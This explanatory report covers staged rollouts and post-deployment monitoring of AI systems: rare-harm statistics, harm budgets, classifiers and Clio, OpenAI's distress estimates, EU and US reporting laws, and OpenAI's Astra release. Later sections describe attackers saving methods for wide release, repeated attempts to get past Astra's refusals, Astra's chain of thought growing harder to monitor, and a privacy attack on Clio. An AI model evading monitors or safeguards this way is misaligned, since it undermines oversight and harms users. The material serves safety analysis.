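These figures depend on staff being able to tell when the chatbot caused a harm, and often they can't. Suppose 20 people in the 1% stage would be admitted to hospital each week without the chatbot, and the chatbot adds five more. The weekly number normally varies by about √20, or 4.5, so 25 admissions in the first week would be weak evidence of harm. Even if monitoring caught every admission, it would take more than seven weeks for the extra cases to reach three times the normal variation. The company would also need a comparison group without the chatbot to know what was normal.

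### Road deaths

In 2013 American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars were no deadlier. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

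This is a minimum, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the company would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, during which it could expect about 96 deaths. That would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. If they were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles.

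Testing for common harms takes much less driving. A company could show that its cars cause no more reported injuries than human drivers by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take the 100 cars two months. For reported crashes of any kind, it would need 1.6 million miles without a crash. Small stages can therefore reveal problems with minor crashes early, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't establish a low rate of deaths.

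The time needed also depends on fleet size. With 3,000 cars, 275 million miles would take five months, so a commercial robotaxi service can collect evidence that a test fleet can't. But the public is exposed to the risk while it does so. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, think this may be tolerable if the company shows that the expected level of safety is acceptable and can rely on feedback after deployment to quickly reduce the remaining uncertainty.

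A company can also shorten the test by using other evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits Kalra and Paddock's question with a method that combines road testing with evidence about how engineers developed and checked the car. The company then has to defend its interpretation of that earlier evidence, which it has an incentive to judge favorably.

Another approach is to estimate only the chance of driving without a failure for a limited future period. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for this from Bishop and colleagues, called "confidence bootstrapping". Safe driving in one stage then supports a claim about the next.

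By the rule of three, ten million miles without a serious crash puts the upper bound on the serious crash rate at roughly three per ten million miles. At that rate, the chance of a serious crash is 26% over the next million miles but only 3% over the next 100,000. The company can therefore make a fairly strong claim about a short next stage long before it can say much about the lifetime of the fleet.

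### A budget for harm

Many software companies choose stage sizes by habit, such as 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm that calculates each size from the results so far. At each stage, the company gives the new version to a random group of users and keeps the old version for the rest. The harm from a stage is the total amount by which users given the new version are worse off than they would have been with the old one.

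Before the rollout, the company sets a harm budget *B*, the most total harm it will accept, and a tolerance *δ*, the largest acceptable chance of exceeding that budget.

The company then divides the tolerance *δ* among the stages. If stage *t* has a chance Δₜ of exceeding the budget, given that earlier stages did not, the chance that every stage stays within it is (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…. This product must be at least 1 − *δ*. If *T* stages share the tolerance equally, each gets 1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*T*). For a tolerance of 5% and five stages, that is 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1.02% each.

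After each stage, the algorithm compares the two groups to estimate the average harm per user and the uncertainty in that estimate. It also estimates the remaining budget. It then finds the largest next group for which the chance of exceeding the budget is no more than that stage's share of the tolerance. If even the smallest group would be too risky, the algorithm sets the next size to zero. The new version goes to at most half of the users, and the company decides separately whether to release it to everyone.

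As a simplified example, suppose the budget is 1,000 extra failed tasks and each stage has a tolerance of 1.02%. A normally distributed quantity has a 1.02% chance of being more than 2.32 standard deviations above its average. The largest group *m* is therefore roughly:

*m* = remaining budget / (estimated harm per user + 2.32 × uncertainty)

Before the first stage, the company expects no difference between the versions, with an uncertainty of 0.1 failed tasks per user. It can include about 1,000 / 0.232, or 4,300 people. Suppose the results reduce the uncertainty to 0.02. If they still show no extra failures, the next group can have about 21,500 people. If they show 0.05 extra failures per user, the first stage has used about 215 of the budget, and the next group can have only about 8,100. (The full method also allows for ordinary variation between users and for uncertainty about past costs,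 which would make these groups somewhat smaller.)

### How well the algorithm works

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on five kinds of simulated data, with 5,000 simulations of each. Every simulation had ten stages, 500 users per stage and a tolerance of 5%. In four of the five tests, including ones with yes-or-no outcomes and frequent extreme values, the rollout exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time. In the fifth, the new version got worse at every stage, and the algorithm failed to keep the risk within the tolerance because it predicted each stage from earlier, better ones.

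Another simulation tested a new version that started out harmful and improved. With a small budget and a low tolerance, the rollout sometimes never reached half the users. Reserving some of the budget for later stages made the expansion faster, because the company still had budget left when the version became beneficial. The schedule LinkedIn's staff had chosen for a real six-stage release roughly matched one the algorithm produced with a reserved budget. But the individual outcomes in that comparison were simulated for privacy reasons, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform in practice.

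The basic method is risky when AI could cause serious harm, partly because it measures net harm, so small benefits to many users can hide a serious injury to one. Li and colleagues offer a more general version that can, for instance, use the worst result across several measures. A deployer should set a separate budget for each severe harm and not let benefits offset that harm.

Second, the basic method can be far too optimistic when no harm has appeared yet. If the deployer estimates variation from the data, as the paper suggests, a clean record gives estimates of zero for both harm and variation, and the algorithm would immediately expand to half of the users. For rare harms, the deployer can instead use the upper bound from the rule of three. In the chatbot example, three clean weeks at 1% give a bound of one harm in 100,000 conversations. With a budget of 50 further serious harms, the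 company could allow five million conversations, which is one week at 10%.

### Users who affect one another

The algorithm assumes that each person's outcome doesn't depend on who else has the new version. Suppose a new model helps fraudsters write better scam messages. The recipients may be in the comparison group or may not be users at all. Harm to the comparison group makes the two groups look more alike, so the new version seems safer than it is.

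The deployer can partly correct this by assigning whole schools, firms or towns at random, but this gives much less information than assigning the same number of people individually. To estimate the effective sample size, statisticians divide the number of people by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number in each cluster and *ρ* measures how similar their outcomes are. With 20 schools of 500 pupils and a *ρ* of 0.05, 10,000 pupils give about as much information as 385 independent ones. A scam can also reach people outside the assigned schools, firms or towns, so the deployer still needs a way for outsiders to report harm.

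### Harm that appears late

A three-week stage can't reveal a harm that takes six weeks to appear. If the company in the chatbot example expands to 10% after three weeks and to everyone after six, all ten million people will have the system by the time the first harm becomes visible.

The simplest correction is to add the delay to the length of the stage, which would make the first stage nine weeks long. The deployer should count only conversations old enough for the harm to have appeared, or the rule of three will give a bound that is too low. The deployer can also track early signs, such as a user starting to talk to the chatbot late every night, though it would need evidence that those signs predict the harm.

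Nine weeks may be too long for a product that changes every month. The deployer could instead always keep a small group several weeks ahead of everyone else. This would give some warning of slow harms, but not of harms that take two years to appear.

### Early users who differ from later ones

Companies that use phased releases usually choose the users for each stage at random from all their customers, but AI developers often start with volunteers, paying customers or security specialists. These early users may be better at spotting mistakes than later users, or may use the system for different things.

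The best correction is to randomise the stages. A company can give every user a random number from 0 to 99, release the system to users with the number 0, and then add those with numbers 1 to 9. The first group will resemble everyone else, apart from chance differences. However, the first stage may include vulnerable people whom the company could have protected by starting with experienced volunteers. A short stage with volunteers followed by a random one is a reasonable compromise, provided the company does not treat the volunteers' results as evidence about everyone.

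Even a stage with randomly chosen users can provide little evidence about a small group. Suppose teenagers account for 2% of the conversations in the 1% stage. Over three weeks they have 30,000 conversations, and monitoring that catches one harm in five is equivalent to checking 6,000 of them. If the company sees no harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is one in 100,000 conversations for all users but one in 2,000 for teenagers. To lower the bound for teenagers, the company could include more of them in the stage or keep them at that stage for longer.

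If a company can't choose users at random, it can weight the results to match the population that will eventually use the system. For example, if teenagers are 2% of early use but will be 10% of later use, each of their conversations should count about five times as much. Weighting can't help with groups that are missing altogether, such as people who speak a language that the first version didn't support.

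### Attackers who wait

A stage that passes without incident is weak evidence about misuse if attackers are saving their best methods for a wider release. Choosing accounts at random doesn't keep attackers out. A criminal with 500 accounts has a 99% chance of getting at least one into a stage open to 1% of accounts, and can then study the system quietly. Selecting verified people or organisations makes this harder.

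The deployer can pay skilled outsiders to attack the system during the stage, and offer enough that reporting a weakness is worth more than saving it for later. It should estimate the risk of misuse mainly from how often these attacks succeed, since the behaviour of ordinary users reveals little about that risk. These measures won't reveal a method that only one attacker knows, so the deployer can also limit how much each new account can do after the expansion, which prevents an attacker who has waited from using the method on a large scale on the first day.

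### A model that changes between stages

If a developer updates a model two weeks into a three-week stage, most of the evidence from that stage is about the old version. Counting all three weeks as evidence about the new version would overstate how much it has been tested, but restarting the stage after every small change could keep the rollout from ever finishing.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a way to give partial credit for earlier evidence. In their example, a driverless car has driven safely in a city during winter, and an assessor wants to know whether its chance of failure in summer is below one in 1,000 per driving scenario. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. The assessor is also 80% confident,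 for each season, that the chance of failure is below one in 10,000.

Many sets of prior beliefs fit those figures, so the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in the claim with no winter evidence and 89.9% confident with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. More winter driving would add little, since it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

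The exchange rate applies only to this example, and the method doesn't yet cover changes to the car's own software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses a similar approach for new versions of a vehicle. For a language model, the hard part is justifying the claim that the new version is no worse. Replaying recent conversations with both versions could help, as could running them side by side in the next stage. A developer who expects to make changes can also reserve part of the harm budget for them, as Li and colleagues suggest.

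Agents can change without a new release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that revise their memory and their way of choosing actions during use. An agent that has worked in an office for six months may behave differently from the one that passed the first stage. The deployer can clear or freeze the memory between stages, or keep some long-running agents in the test group. It should also count each task, rather than each step, as one case, because a small early error can affect every later step. If an agent completes 50 tasks of 200 steps each, the sample size for the rule of three is 50, not 10,000.

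In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike was releasing new versions of its software first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it sent rapid configuration updates to all its customers' machines at once. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says it withdrew a faulty update of this kind after 78 minutes. By then the update had sent more than 8 million Windows machines into repeated restarts, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. CrowdStrike had trusted the update partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked. But its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new update made the software look for a 21st input when it had only 20. None of the earlier updates had used that input, so their success was no evidence about this fault. The fault crashed machines so quickly that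 a first stage of a thousand machines would probably have revealed it within minutes. CrowdStrike has since started staging these updates too, with a waiting period after each expansion.

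## Watching the system once people use it

The example of a chatbot with ten million users assumed that monitoring caught one serious harm in five. A real company has to estimate that share for each kind of harm, and the share may be close to zero for harm that happens after the user closes the chat window.

### Behaviour, use and effects

A deployer can monitor how the system behaves, how people use it, and what effects that use has. With a homework chatbot, the deployer would want to know how often the answers are wrong, how often pupils copy them unchanged, and how much the pupils know at the end of the year. The deployer's records contain evidence about the answers and some about the copying. Only the school has the exam results, which also depend on teachers, families and the difficulty of the exam.

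In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the problems practitioners face from three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and from 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it follows the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. For large-scale effects, they found that there are no settled measures of benefit to people and that incident records can't easily capture a harm spread thinly across thousands of people.

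The effects of an AI system are especially hard to measure when the people who know someone was harmed don't know that person was using it. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how serious her condition was. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. OpenAI's systems had processed the conversations, but a chatbot company has no routine way to learn that a user has died.

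### Automated classifiers

An automated classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that labels messages by type, such as threats or requests for malicious software. It can check far more messages than any human team, but it detects only the categories its designers chose. It also flags some messages wrongly and misses others it should have flagged.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, looked for mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers by having a second model rate how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat scores. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of one group of conversations devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers treated the second model's ratings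 as correct, so this check could not reveal mistakes that the second model and the classifiers shared.

### Summaries of conversations

Clio is Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in conversations that nobody defined in advance. First, a model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and uses these numbers to group the descriptions. A larger model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups that come from too few user accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts see the remaining summaries but not the conversations.

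In a test, Clio put 94% of almost 20,000 invented conversations in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. None of the individual conversations broke the company's rules, so a classifier that checked them one at a time would not have flagged them.

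Clio is much less useful for detecting rare events. One user planning a serious crime doesn't form a group, and the minimum group size that protects privacy would also hide the first few cases of a new harm. Anthropic drops that minimum for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent or show what people did after a conversation.

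In 2026 Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, run their own studies with the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that each group analysed about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work, such as legal or financial questions, in more than half of the conversations it studied. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

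The outside groups never saw the conversations, which made it hard to catch mistakes such as a badly worded question, which can sort conversations into misleading categories. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the originals, but some that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, whose users do less casual and creative writing. Anthropic also removed or altered some categories that described ways around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of each study. The groups can publish findings that embarrass the company, but Anthropic decides who gets access.

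### Complaints, test accounts and public records

User complaints can reveal a problem that no classifier covers, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. Participants in the NIST workshops said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Someone who believes a chatbot's false medical advice has no reason to complain, and the person in an altered photograph may not have an account to complain from. Complaints can also fall because users have given up.

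Outside researchers can open accounts and test a service themselves. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, did this with the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced for teenagers in August 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that the testers used more than a dozen accounts to hold conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and that alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. The test is enough to give OpenAI a specific fault to investigate, though it used too few accounts to show how often alerts fail.

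Incident reports share the weaknesses of public catalogues, which depend on news coverage and don't record how often systems are used. Workshop participants added that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Participants were also unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Public statistics cover people whether or not they use the system, but they rarely record who used it. Suppose a country has 7,000 suicides a year, half of them among people who use chatbots. If chatbots raised the risk for those users by 2%, that would add about 70 deaths a year. Chance alone typically moves the annual total by about 84 (the square root of 7,000), so the national figures would not reveal the increase, or a decrease of the same size.

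### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The company wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign, asked mental health experts to review them, and used automated systems to look for the signs in real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the percentages in the table. The number of people is based on 800 million weekly users, roughly the total at the time.

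| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The share of users counts only those who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

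Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Those two groups total 2.4 million people, or fewer if some people are in both. NPR's figure of 1.35 million people expressing suicidal plans or intent each week comes from applying the 2025 percentage to a later total of 900 million users, which is valid only if the percentage has not changed. Weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a year. That number could range from 1.2 million, if the same people showed suicidal intent every week, to more than 60 million, if they were different people each week.

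The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. A classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 40 messages correctly and about 100 wrongly, so the raw count is nearly three times the true one. A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

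With the right figures, the formula gives 50 per 100,000. But if the company thinks the false-alarm rate is 0.12% when it is actually 0.1%, the formula gives only 25. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can greatly change its numbers, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. It did not publish the error rates, so outsiders can't work out how far off the estimates might be.

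### What OpenAI changed, and the measured effect

OpenAI published the estimates along with an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's main model. The company had trained the model to recognise distress better, avoid agreeing with delusions, and direct people to professional help. It also made crisis hotlines easier to reach, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions.

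The company measured the effect in three ways. It estimated how often the new model's replies broke its guidelines in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5. It asked clinicians to compare the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o, an older model. It also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
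|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in bad replies in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in bad replies, by clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good replies in difficult tests, old GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good replies in difficult tests, new GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

All three measures improved, so the replies probably did get better by OpenAI's standards, but none of the measures covers what happened to the users. OpenAI also did not give the starting rate, so the 65% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The difficult tests can't show which, because, as OpenAI notes in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, they have the same limit as the Challenging Prompts. Clinicians rating the same reply agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion.

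Critics doubt that better replies are enough. Experts cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* warn that chatbots can encourage dependence and reinforce harmful thoughts, especially in people with a history of mental illness. Long conversations are a particular worry, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already listed them as a situation where its safeguards could fall short.

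OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations but gave no new estimates of how many users were in distress. By October, the company had results from such tests. Newer models followed the safety rules in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article. Even at the 99% rate, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 39% chance of containing at least one failure if each reply failed independently. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer conversations would be affected, but each of those would contain repeated failures. A company should therefore report the share of conversations with a failure as well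 as the share of replies.

The article also cites two outside studies that found newer models safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusions. These studies are better evidence than OpenAI's own tests, but they still assess the models' replies rather than how the replies affect people.

### Why a rate among users does not show cause

A rate of 0.15% is compatible with ChatGPT causing harm, benefit or no effect, so OpenAI's estimates don't show that it made anyone suicidal. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that people who feel they would burden others are drawn to a chatbot that is free, always available and nonjudgmental. If many people come to ChatGPT because they are already in distress, the rate among users could be high even if the chatbot helped most of them.

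Individual cases can't settle the overall question either. Digital Trends reports at least seven suicides linked to long ChatGPT conversations and at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. A transcript may be strong evidence that a chatbot encouraged a particular person, but it can't show what that person would have done without the chatbot or how many other people a similar conversation helped.

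The same problem affects evidence that a safeguard works. OpenAI reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. But many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to show the reminder in a random half of qualifying conversations and compare how soon conversations ended with and without it.

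A similar experiment could measure the effect on people's health. The company would randomly give some consenting users a version with, for example, a less affectionate tone or a stricter limit on long sessions. Weeks later, researchers would ask everyone in both groups, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, about their sleep, loneliness and contact with friends. They would have to choose these outcomes in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever result looked best. The experiment would show the effect of the changed feature, but measuring the effect of having a chatbot at all would require a group that didn't use one.

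Experiments on rare outcomes need very large groups. If 20 of every 100,000 users went to hospital for self-harm in a month, an experiment would need about eight million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. ChatGPT has enough users, but the researchers would need permission to see millions of hospital records. A smaller study could measure distress with a questionnaire, which gives information about every participant.

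It would be wrong to withhold a safeguard the company has good reason to think saves lives. But if engineers need three weeks to introduce it everywhere, they can choose at random who gets it first, and the people still waiting form a comparison group. Researchers can also look for accidental experiments. ChatGPT's teenage version turns on automatically for users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18, so comparing users just below and just above that age could reveal some of its effects. Turning 18 brings other changes, such as leaving school, and OpenAI sometimes has to guess a user's age, so the result would be less reliable than that of a random trial.

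### Uses and harms that nobody records

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can watch public forums and ask hosting companies what they see, but it can't observe a copy on someone's own computer.

Business use can be almost as hard to see. Some customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their data, and Anthropic excludes some of these accounts even from safety investigations. Anthropic explains in an appendix that the outside studies in 2026 covered no Team, Enterprise or API customers. A hospital whose developer doesn't keep its data may be the only organisation able to examine the conversations, so it should not assume that the developer is doing so. Hospital staff may also use chatbots through personal accounts that their managers can't see.

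A conversation may not look suspicious even when it leads to harm to a third party. For example, a request for a letter complaining to a landlord looks the same whether the tenant's complaint is true or invented. A deployer can let people without an account report harm, and can label the system's messages so that recipients know which company to contact.

To detect harm that develops slowly, a deployer needs to follow the same people over time. It could invite a random group of users to answer the same questions every few months for two years. People who become unwell may stop answering, so the deployer should try to find out why participants leave. It should also recruit a similar group of people who don't use the system, for comparison. If the model changes several times during the study, the results will apply to the service as a whole rather than to any one version.

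### The privacy cost

To find people in danger, a company has to examine conversations that users may have thought were private. With a tool like Clio, employees read fewer of these conversations, but software still processes them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that an attacker who knew a person's age, sex and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65% of targeted conversations. The targets were invented patients, and the share fell when Clio analysed more conversations at once.

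Anthropic said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on who can use Clio. It had hired outside testers to examine the data from its 2026 pilot, who could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues think the testers assumed too weak an attacker, particularly now that the company publishes some of the summaries. They prefer a system with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, though a stronger guarantee generally means less detail about small groups.

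Some safeguards require people to read conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets an adult name someone for the company to notify in a crisis. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify that contact, and a small team of trained staff reviews the situation before sending a brief message. This could save a life, but it could also lead someone to stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that doesn't monitor its users. OpenAI would then record fewer people in distress.

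Deciding how long to keep conversations involves a similar trade-off. A company that deletes everything after a day has less for a thief to steal, but it can't investigate a death that a family reports three months later. It could delete most conversations quickly, keep a small random sample for longer, and restrict who can read any of them.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

The EU AI Act's main monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants and many medical devices. Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system, have competent people oversee it, and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using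 the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. Makers of medical devices report most incidents under separate device rules.

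A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* notes that there are no validated methods or agreed measures for this kind of monitoring, so companies can use the delay to work out how to comply.

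Under the EU AI Act, a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, but Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks,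 and neither would normally require a company to report one user's suicide.

Another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in danger or because the operator has become better at recognising them, so regulators would also need to know how many cases the operator misses.

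## Deciding whether to widen, hold or withdraw

At each gate, someone has to use the monitoring evidence to decide whether more people get the system. Many companies hold a review meeting between stages, but the meeting is a gate only if it can end in a refusal. A gate needs evidence specified in advance, a person with the authority to refuse, and a default of not proceeding.

Before anyone sees the results, the deployer should write down what evidence it will require, because people who have worked on a product for a year can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result. The person who decides must be able to refuse without permission from anyone whose bonus depends on the launch. If data arrive late or a reviewer is ill, a default of staying at the current stage delays the rollout, while a default of continuing extends the system to more people simply because nobody stopped it.

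The two-period example shows how much the authority to stop a rollout is worth. If the company always stops when it sees a problem, a 5% stage followed by full release is worth 10*q* − 2.1, where *q* is the chance that the stage reveals a bad system. If it stops only a fraction *a* of the time, the plan is worth 10*qa* − 2.1. With a *q* of 80%, a company that always stops gets 5.9, and one that gives in to pressure half the time gets 1.9. Even perfect monitoring, with a *q* of 100%, would raise the second company's result only to 2.9.

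### A rule for three decisions

Suppose a deployer has set a limit of 50 hateful replies per 100,000. It can widen access if the whole plausible range for the true rate is below the limit, withdraw the system if the whole range is above it, and otherwise hold. The table applies this rule to three possible results, using 95% ranges and assuming that staff label every reply correctly.

| Replies checked | Hateful replies found | Rate per 100,000 | Plausible range | Decision |
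|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6 | 30 | 11 to 65 | Hold |
| 80,000 | 24 | 30 | 19 to 45 | Widen |
| 20,000 | 20 | 100 | 61 to 154 | Withdraw |

The first two results have the same estimated rate, but the first sample is too small to justify widening access. The deployer should also set the date of the check in advance. If staff check the rate every day and widen access on the first good day, a system whose true rate is slightly above the limit may eventually pass by luck. A rate is the wrong test for some harms. One confirmed death, for example, may be enough to pause a rollout while staff investigate.

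### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI sets out the main rules for its gates in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so it needs safeguards during development too.

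OpenAI classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. On 18 August many of the paused projects were still waiting to move to more secure computers, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. It had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) meant to prepare models for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement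 learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI therefore treated uncertainty about the threshold as a reason to stop, which is the right default. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was also rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds. Much of the framework dated from 2023, so OpenAI had good reason to revise it. But a company that changes its rules while reviewing a model can fit the rules to that model, perhaps without meaning to. It can guard against this by requiring the model to pass both the old rules and the new ones.

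OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and to respect security restrictions, and added monitoring that can stop activity that seems unauthorised. In tests of attempts to get round its safeguards on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Exame's *OpenAI limita modelo 'poderoso' após IA atingir nível crítico de risco cibernético* (2026). Even with Astra's higher refusal rate, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt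 had an independent 8.5% chance of success. The model's refusals therefore need to be combined with monitoring that detects repeated attempts. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk.

But InfoQ reports that testing showed Astra's chain of thought had become substantially less useful for monitoring, so OpenAI was releasing a more dangerous model whose intentions were harder to detect. A company should specify in advance, in its written gate, how much of a decline it will accept and what other protection would make up for it.

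OpenAI began the release on 3 September with selected organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

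The release came two days after the designation, which left outsiders almost no time to question the decision. This does not mean that OpenAI rushed the work, because it had been strengthening its safeguards for weeks.

Access widened in other ways over the next two months. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. On 5 November, it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity agent, according to its *Safety* page. An agent that runs all day has more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot that runs only when prompted, so such an agent needs its own gate even if the underlying model has already passed one.

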